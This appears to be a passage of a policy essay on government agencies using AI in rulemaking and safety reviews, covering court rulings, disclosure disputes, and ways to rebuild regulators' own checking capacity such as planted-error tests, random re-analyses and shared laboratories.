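Zerzan said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough." That is not unlawful in itself, since courts require only that a rule be reasonable. But a hurried proofreader can approve a draft that contains an error serious enough to lose a case. Some staff feared that mistakes would lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department had fewer people to check drafts after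 a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

Ascher argues that an agency cannot meet its legal duties by proofreading a model's output and must confirm for itself that the reasoning is sound. Such checking could take about as much human judgement as writing a rule the ordinary way, which would remove much of the saving. Ascher calls the argument reasonable but untested. It may be tested soon, because a staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the FAA, which was still unpublished at the time.

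### A ruling about ChatGPT

The most informative ruling so far concerns grants rather than safety. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge McMahon (2026) found that the government had unlawfully cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. To help choose them, an official from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The official did not define DEI, and nobody on the team read the grant applications.

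The cancellation letters carried the name of the endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. He did not know that ChatGPT had written some of the reasons, and when lawyers showed him examples, he agreed that some made no sense. He had already asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reasons showed no link to DEI, but its officials refused. Better checking by the endowment would therefore not have been enough, because the people checking could not stop the decision.

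The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", PBS reported. An agency that uses AI remains responsible for the result. But McMahon decided the case on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority. She did not rule on whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, so the case leaves open how much checking that standard requires.

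The case also shows how hard it can be to learn that an agency used AI. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. The ChatGPT evidence emerged only after McMahon ordered the government to produce further documents, of which there were about 3,700. Courts seldom issue such an order because they normally accept the record the agency compiled.

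### White House rules and the EPA's secret assessments

A White House budget office memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, sets more specific duties for agencies that use "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health, safety or rights. Before using such a tool, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. The agency must then monitor the tool, train its operators, and make sure they can oversee it and intervene. Officials can waive some of these duties, and outsiders generally cannot sue an agency just for ignoring such guidance.

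Agencies also decide for themselves which tools count as high-impact. The EPA says its AI comment summaries are not the "principal basis" for decisions, and this keeps the summaries outside these rules. The same reasoning could exempt a tool that summarises a drug application, because the decision officially rests on the reviewer's judgement, even if the reviewer never learns of a study that the summary left out.

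Outsiders have had little success in finding out how the EPA applies the guidance. *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives one side's account, that of PEER, which campaigns on behalf of public employees in environmental agencies. PEER and the Free Information Group asked in March 2026 for records on the EPA's use of AI in assessing chemicals. The EPA identified its public list of AI uses and its final impact assessments for high-impact tools, but withheld the assessments, saying they were part of its internal deliberations. It said it had no records in 13 other categories. The groups appealed in September.

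Agencies have good reason to keep some deliberations private, because staff may criticise a tool more frankly in confidence. That reason is weaker for a final assessment of a tool already in use. The EPA could at least publish the test results and error rates and withhold the staff's opinions. Without the assessments, the public can't tell whether the EPA tested its tools thoroughly.

### Britain and the European Union

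UK law has come closer to a general duty to check an AI tool. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition, partly because the force had never verified, directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. For commercial reasons, the supplier would not reveal its training data, but the court held that this did not release the police from their own duty. But the ruling rests on equality law, so it does not oblige a medicines regulator to check whether an AI summary of a drug trial is accurate.

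British public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and courts often require reasons for the sake of fairness. Officials may take decisions in a minister's name, but the courts have not settled whether software can do so without a statute that allows it.

EU institutions must give reasons for their legal acts, and they can delegate only limited powers to outside bodies. They must also examine the evidence carefully. In 1991 the European Court of Justice struck down a customs decision about a Japanese electron microscope that a Munich university had imported. The European Commission had followed the advice of a group of experts, but nothing showed that the experts knew the relevant sciences or had consulted anyone who did. By the same logic, a court could strike down a decision based on an AI analysis that nobody at the agency was competent to assess.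 Agencies would then have something close to a legal duty to maintain the capacity to verify such analyses, though no court appears to have extended the ruling this far.

EU data protection law also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Having an official merely approve a computer's answer may therefore not satisfy the law. But these rules protect individuals whose data a computer processes, and would rarely apply to a reactor licence.

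### What courts cannot reach

Courts review only the decisions that somebody challenges, and in safety regulation refusals are easier to challenge than approvals. A company that fails to get approval has a clear right to sue and often the money to do it. People whom a wrongly approved product might harm often don't know it yet, or can't show a court that they have enough at stake. In 2024 the US Supreme Court dismissed a case against the FDA's looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it had no right to sue, so it never considered the FDA's evidence. In 2025 it held that Texas could not challenge an NRC licence for a nuclear waste store because the state had not formally joined the licensing proceeding. An agency that worries mainly about lawsuits may therefore check its refusals more carefully than its approvals.

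Courts also seldom review a decision not to act. If an AI tool wrongly ranks a factory as low-risk and the agency never inspects it, there is usually nothing to challenge.

Even when a case reaches court, judges mostly see what the agency wrote. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules and that readers may not detect it, so potential challengers lack the facts they need (paper abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Courts also presume that officials have done their jobs properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

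This presumption was more reasonable when a long, coherent explanation took weeks of work, because somebody had to study the evidence to write it. AI can now write one for a decision that nobody checked. In the earlier example of a drug company whose miscount made a 10% fall in deaths look like 20%, an AI model could write a coherent explanation of why a 20% fall justifies approval. A judge would find no contradiction among its figures, tables and reasons.

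Opponents can also use AI, which may let them search a long record for errors more cheaply. This makes careless drafting riskier for agencies, but opponents still can't check data they can't see, such as confidential patient files. Judges could require agencies to include AI prompts and outputs in the record, though an agency that does not save its prompts would have little to hand over. McMahon applied a standard under which the record includes everything decision-makers considered, even indirectly, and AI output seems to fit that description.

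A successful court challenge may also achieve less in future. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*, the Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel an agency's rule for everyone. If the Court says they may not, a badly reasoned AI-drafted rule could stay in force for everyone except the people who successfully challenged it.

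## What would it take to rebuild the capacity to check?

Britain's nuclear regulator and Japan's medicines agency each took more than a decade to build up their expertise from a low point. AI did not cause their shortages, but an agency that depended on AI would need much the same things: expert staff, raw data, its own tools, time, practice, the power to refuse an application, and secure funding.

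### Expert staff at competitive pay

In December 2008, a review led by government adviser Tim Stone found that Britain's nuclear inspectorate had 169 trained inspectors and needed 228. Stone wanted new recruits to earn 25% more, according to Personnel Today's *25% pay increase needed to meet nuclear safety watchdog recruitment target*. Interest in nuclear power had declined since the 1980s and fewer graduates had the right training, so the inspectorate competed with industry for a small, ageing group of specialists.

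The government raised nuclear inspectors' pay in 2007 and again in 2008–09, and the inspectorate opened offices in London and Cheltenham, where it expected to recruit more easily. Many more inspectors joined, but DECC's *Creation of the Statutory Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)* (2011), the government's assessment of its plan for an independent regulator, reports that a substantial number of posts were still vacant and attributes this to the limits of civil service employment. Leftly's *The reactors are coming but the nuclear inspectors are going* reports that the new regulator, ONR, left the civil service pay bands in April 2014, and that a fairly junior inspector then started on £65,000.

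According to a question in ONR's *Inspector roles and pay* (2021), ONR had a workforce of 659, including 382 inspectors. This total isn't comparable with the earlier 169, because it also covers specialists in security, fire safety and the tracking of nuclear material. A government review, BEIS's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), found that ONR was effective and respected for its technical ability. The review came more than 13 years after Stone's and relied on documents and interviews, which can't show how many errors the inspectors catch.

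World Nuclear News' *UK regulator projects 10% annual growth in 'frontline' staff to 2020* reports that ONR expected its yearly costs to rise from £64 million in 2015–16 to £85.4 million in 2019–20, mostly to pay for more nuclear specialists. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) still lists a lack of skills across the industry among its challenges.

### Three powers at the NRC

The US Congress tried to help the NRC with its staffing through the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which let the agency hire people directly, set pay more flexibly, and award bonuses for recruitment and performance. By July 2026 the NRC had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people but had not used its new hiring or pay-setting powers, GAO found. The bonuses went to fewer than 1% of the staff, during a period when the agency lost about 500 people. The NRC had forecast that hiring and higher pay under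 the Act would cost between $2.3 million and $5.5 million, according to Exchange Monitor's *NRC forecasts up to $5.5M in ADVANCE Act pay increases*.

Direct hiring would address a known weakness at the NRC. FEDweek's *NRC Policies Aid Retention, but Long Process Hampers Recruitment, Says Report* describes an inspector general's finding that the agency was good at keeping staff but hired so slowly that it risked losing applicants to other employers. At the time, a third of its employees were eligible to retire.

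NRC officials told GAO that they had been busy with a reorganisation and first needed to finish a planning tool that would show which skills the agency lacked. Identifying those gaps first makes sense in principle, because pay rises can easily go to the wrong people, but the NRC has postponed the tool several times and experts kept leaving in the meantime. The NRC also can't tell which incentives work. GAO recommended in 2023 that it set benchmarks for this, and three years later the NRC had a plan for using the new powers but no measures of their effect. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the NRC carried out none of GAO's nine priority recommendations from May 2025, though not all of them concerned staffing.

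Legal powers are not enough without managers who use them. Similarly, for years Europe's medicines agencies could demand patient data but had too few people to analyse it.

### Access to raw data and models

Japan's medicines agency, the PMDA, was already growing when it set out to analyse clinical data itself, and the change still took nearly seven years. The agency had 154 reviewers when it opened in 2004 and about 560 by 2020, according to Pink Sheet's *PMDA Eyes More Japan-First Approvals In Access Push* (2020). Japanese ministers agreed to the change in 2013. The agency began accepting patient data in standard electronic formats in October 2016, and the transition period ended in March 2020. By then it had received 116 sets of data and was using them in its reviews, according to Sekino's *Current Status of Electronic Submission of Study Data* (2020).

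Companies must also hand over the programs that produced their analysis, under the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Notification on Handling of Submission of Electronic Study Data* (2022). Reviewers can therefore look for mistakes that recomputing the published figures might not explain, such as a program that misreads dates. Companies pay to convert their data. The agency has to advise them, and had held 387 consultations by March 2020. It also has to maintain its checking software, and PMDA's *New Drug Review with Electronic Data* lists an update as recent as December 2026.

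To check an AI-generated analysis, the agency would need the records required to rerun it and the output of every run the applicant discarded. Storing these is cheap, but a rerun also needs the same version of the model, so the applicant should agree with the supplier in advance how long that version will stay available. No regulator has as much experience with such records as Japan's regulator has with patient data.

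Some evidence has to come from outside the file. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), which covers GAO's own use of AI, states that AI "cannot replace first-hand evidence" from site visits and interviews. GAO plans to have people review AI-generated content before use and to include AI-generated data in its routine reliability checks. It rates its own work on data and infrastructure at the lowest of three maturity levels, so even an audit agency has only begun to work out how to do this.

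### Tools the agency controls

An agency controls a tool if the agency can run it, change its settings and test it without asking the applicant or the supplier. The NRC's accident codes largely meet this standard, but a commercial AI service usually doesn't, because the supplier can alter or withdraw the model.

Alternatively, the agency could download a model and run it on its own computers. It could then keep the same version for years, repeat an old review exactly, and plant errors without revealing them to a supplier. The agency would have to pay for computers, security and engineers, and the model might be less capable than the best commercial ones. A reasonable compromise is to use commercial models to find documents and keep the calculations that support a decision in software the agency owns. The evidence for this condition comes mainly from conventional software, and there is little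 yet on whether owning an AI model makes a regulator better at checking.

### Time that deadlines cannot take

Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay fees and the FDA works to review deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals then bunched just before the deadlines, and that this was associated with more safety problems after the drugs reached the market, according to the review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. Reviewers may have rushed, but difficult drugs may also have been more likely to take until the deadline.

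Japan's rules offer some protection. The PMDA checks a company's data files on arrival, and if they contain a serious fault, the review doesn't start until the company corrects it. That delay doesn't count towards the agency's target. Other agencies could stop the clock in the same way when an applicant can't produce the source for an AI-written statement. They should then publish the applicant's total wait as well as the official review time, because otherwise managers could improve their figures by stopping the clock too often.

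An agency can also reserve part of its reviewers' time for checks they choose themselves. If 100 reviewers each spend 10% of their time on these checks, the agency needs about 11 more reviewers to handle the same number of applications.

### Regular practice without AI

Airlines have long had to maintain pilots' manual flying skills even though autopilot usually does the flying. In 2013, the FAA advised US airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed, after an analysis of flight data found that manual flying errors had increased. Pilots also have to pass regular tests in simulators.

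A drug agency could have each reviewer complete some reviews without AI. In the earlier example, a review takes ten months without AI and six months with it. If one review in ten were done without AI, the average would rise to 6.4 months, and the agency would complete about 6% fewer reviews. New reviewers would need to do a much larger share of their reviews without AI. If a second team used AI to review the same applications, the agency would also learn what each method misses.

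There is no good evidence on how much practice is enough, so an agency should test whether the practice works.

### The power to refuse

An applicant who knows the agency will approve a submission it can't check has little reason to make checking possible. Outright refusal is drastic, though, and officials may hesitate to use it. When the evidence doesn't support a claim, Mukundan and colleagues propose allowing a narrower use, asking for more evidence, withdrawing the claim, or reconsidering decisions that relied on it. They were writing about AI judgements of people, such as job applicants, but the approach suits products too. If a company can't show how its AI tool classified side effects in elderly patients, the agency could approve the drug for younger adults only.

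The NRC said in 2024 that it would very rarely accept an incomplete application and would instead begin parts of the review before formally accepting the application. In April 2026, it told GAO that it would not write procedures for scheduling reviews of incomplete applications, because it considered them unlikely. Starting early can save months, but staff still need a clear point at which missing evidence stops the work.

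An agency that refuses approval faces lawsuits and political criticism, and sometimes delays a good product. But refusing, or threatening to refuse, can make companies disclose information. Volkswagen explained its software only after regulators threatened to keep its new models off the market.

### Funding that the regulated party cannot cut

Industry can pay for a regulator without controlling it if the law sets the fees. Companies supplied 96% of the income of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation in 2015–16. Japan raised its fee for a new drug application from 9.8 million yen (about $85,000) to 23.8 million yen (about $207,000) to pay for more reviewers (Mitsumori, 2007).

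Such fees protect an agency from an angry company but not from a fall in business. Pharma Japan's *PMDA Stops Increasing Review Staff, Current Review-Time Targets to Remain Unchanged* (2017) reports that the agency stopped adding reviewers that year to keep its review division out of deficit. Government Executive found that the NRC's budget grew by 57% between 2005 and 2011 because the NRC expected many new reactors. Cheap natural gas and the Fukushima accident then reduced interest in building them, and the agency shrank. An agency would do better to pay for training and software maintenance from a yearly charge on every licence holder, or from taxes, and to bill applicants only for work on their own applications. The NRC charges both kinds of fee. A government can restrict this income even if companies can't. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) traces the NRC's new caps on service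 fees to a presidential order.

Britain's work and pensions department used to sponsor ONR, which BEIS's review said was meant to reinforce the regulator's independence from the energy minister. On 1 August 2026, the government moved this administrative role to the energy department, which is responsible for nuclear energy policy and wants more reactors. ONR still makes its own decisions.

### Planted errors

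An agency can measure how well it checks analyses by planting known errors in them and counting how many its reviewers find. This is a more direct measure than staff numbers or budgets, which don't show how many errors reviewers catch. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

Suppose that an official adds 50 errors to a copy of a submission and keeps a list of them. A team of reviewers then finds 35 of the planted errors and 14 real ones. Its catch rate is 35 out of 50, or 70%. If the team is equally good at finding real errors, the 14 it found are about 70% of the total:

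14 ÷ 0.70 = 20

The submission therefore contained about 20 real errors, of which the team missed about 6. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 56% to 81%, which implies between 3 and 11 missed errors. The true uncertainty is wider, because luck also affects how many real errors the team found.

The test's main weakness is that it assumes real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. A wrong digit is easy to plant and fairly easy to catch, so a test of only wrong digits would overstate the team's ability to catch errors. The official should also remove important facts and present safety limits as ordinary operating values, because citation checks miss these errors. Reviewers shouldn't know which submissions contain planted errors, and the official decision must use the clean copy.

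An agency can check whether its staff are becoming dependent on AI by testing how many planted errors they catch with and without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the unaided catch rate from 70% to 60%, the agency would need about 350 planted errors in each of the two tests it compares. A small agency would have to combine results from several years to reach that number.

### Redoing submissions at random

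An agency can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the analyses they review. To find out how often serious errors get through in practice, it can choose past submissions at random and have a new team redo each analysis in full without seeing the first review.

If 5% of submissions contain a material error, meaning one that could change the decision, each randomly chosen submission has a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that 60 of them are all sound is

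0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If 5% of submissions contain a material error, an agency whose new team checks 59 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the team finds none, the agency can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%. This assumes that the team never misses an error. If it misses one in five, it must check 74 submissions to give the same assurance.

Staff need to randomly select the submissions they check. They would probably find more errors by picking the ones that look suspicious, but they wouldn't learn how common errors are in the rest.

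Sixty complete re-analyses, at 500 hours each and the NRC's full hourly rate, would cost about $9.5 million. A nuclear regulator also may not receive 60 comparable applications in ten years. It could instead check 60 important calculations chosen at random from a few applications, which would show how often calculations are wrong but not how often decisions are. None of the regulators discussed here appears to have published results from either kind of test on its AI-assisted reviews.

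### In-house staff, a shared laboratory or outside experts

Few agencies can afford a specialist in every field. They can build full capacity in-house, share a laboratory with other agencies or countries, or hire outside experts to check a sample.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full in-house capacity | Staff practise daily and can follow up a doubt at once | High cost, with little work for some specialists between applications |
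| Shared laboratory | Members split the cost of rare skills and equipment | Queues, and one mistake can affect every member |
| Sampling with outside experts | Low cost and a fresh view | Most submissions get no deep check, and many experts also work for industry |

Countries save the most by sharing specialist reviewers when each country receives few applications. Suppose a reactor review needs a team of 20 specialists who each cost £150,000 a year, or £3 million in total. A country with two applications a year would pay £1.5 million per application. If five such countries shared the team and it could handle all ten applications, the cost would fall to £300,000 per application.

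However, countries that share a laboratory lose some protection against missed errors. If three agencies each catch 70% of errors independently and tell each other what they find, together they catch about 97%. A single laboratory would have to catch as many on its own. In practice, the three agencies would miss some of the same errors, so the laboratory's disadvantage would be smaller.

ONR already works with the NRC and Canada's nuclear regulator on a common approach to assessing small reactor designs. It also works with the NRC and European partners to speed up reviews of designs that another country has assessed. This cooperation can avoid a great deal of duplicate work, but the NRC's staff losses could weaken checking in Britain if ONR came to rely on American reviews that it could no longer test.

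The best arrangement is probably a mix of in-house staff, a shared laboratory and outside experts. Each agency needs a permanent team for its most common decisions, which must also be able to frame questions for specialists and judge their answers. A shared laboratory makes sense for rare skills, such as modelling molten salt reactors. Outside experts are most useful for redoing a random sample of the work, including some of the laboratory's. An agency with no experts of its own couldn't tell whether the laboratory or the outside experts had done a good job.

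### Would this delay useful products?

The strongest objection to rebuilding this capacity is that more checking means more delay, and delay can also lead to deaths. In the *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (UK Parliament, 2026), the British government accepts the review's finding that the country's nuclear regulation is "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious". If reactors take longer to open, gas-fired power stations may run for longer.

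But a shortage of experts also causes delay. Britain's inspectorate was slow to start assessing two new reactor designs because it lacked staff, Nuclear Engineering International reported. DECC estimated that an independent regulator would cost an extra £8.7 million a year and save £12.9 million, entirely through shorter delays. Its estimates of the ten-year result ranged from a £21 million loss to a £100 million gain. Part of the benefit depended on a new reactor opening in 2018, which didn't happen.

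Japan is a better example. In 2008–11, the typical new drug reached Japan 4.3 years after its first approval anywhere in the world. By 2016–19 the gap was 1.3 years, and the PMDA's chief executive attributed most of the improvement to the larger review staff. By the agency's own account, safety warnings and withdrawals were no more common among drugs that Japan approved first. The PMDA has remained fast since it began requiring patient data. Its median approval time in the 2024 financial year was 290 days, compared with 356 at the FDA's drug centre, according to *Regulatory Science for Veterinary Therapeutic Innovation*.

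Japan hasn't solved the whole problem. *Approval lag and loss for biologic-device combination products* reports that 86 drugs approved in both the United States and the European Union were not even in development in Japan in March 2023. Most came from small companies or were for children or rare diseases. Demands for data may discourage some small companies, though the paper points to changes in the industry and in companies' priorities.

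Some checks will still cause delay, and whether they are worth it depends on the stakes and on whether the agency can reverse its decision. An extra check is worthwhile if

p × H > d × B

where p is the chance that the check prevents a harmful mistake, H is the harm the mistake would do before anyone could reverse it, d is the delay in months, and B is the benefit lost in each month of delay.

Suppose a drug would save 100 lives a month and an extra check takes one month. The check has a 1% chance of revealing a flaw that would kill 3,000 people before the agency noticed and withdrew the drug. On average, the check would save 30 lives, but 100 people would die because of the delay, so the agency should approve the drug and do the check afterwards. Suppose instead that the product is a permanent implant with the same benefit, but the flaw would kill 20,000 people because surgeons couldn't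 safely remove the implant. The check would then save 200 lives on average, so the agency should wait. In a real case most of these numbers would be guesses, but planted-error tests would give the agency some basis for estimating the chance that a check reveals a flaw.

The same reasoning applies outside medicine. A regulator can order a reactor to shut down, but it can't undo the contamination from an accident. Within hours, an AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

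Delays will probably be worst during the rebuilding, because the experts who review applications also have to train newcomers. If ten of them each teach for one day a week, the agency loses the equivalent of two full-time reviewers until the newcomers can work alone. It could limit the delays by assigning its experts to the decisions that are hardest to reverse and checking the others after approval.
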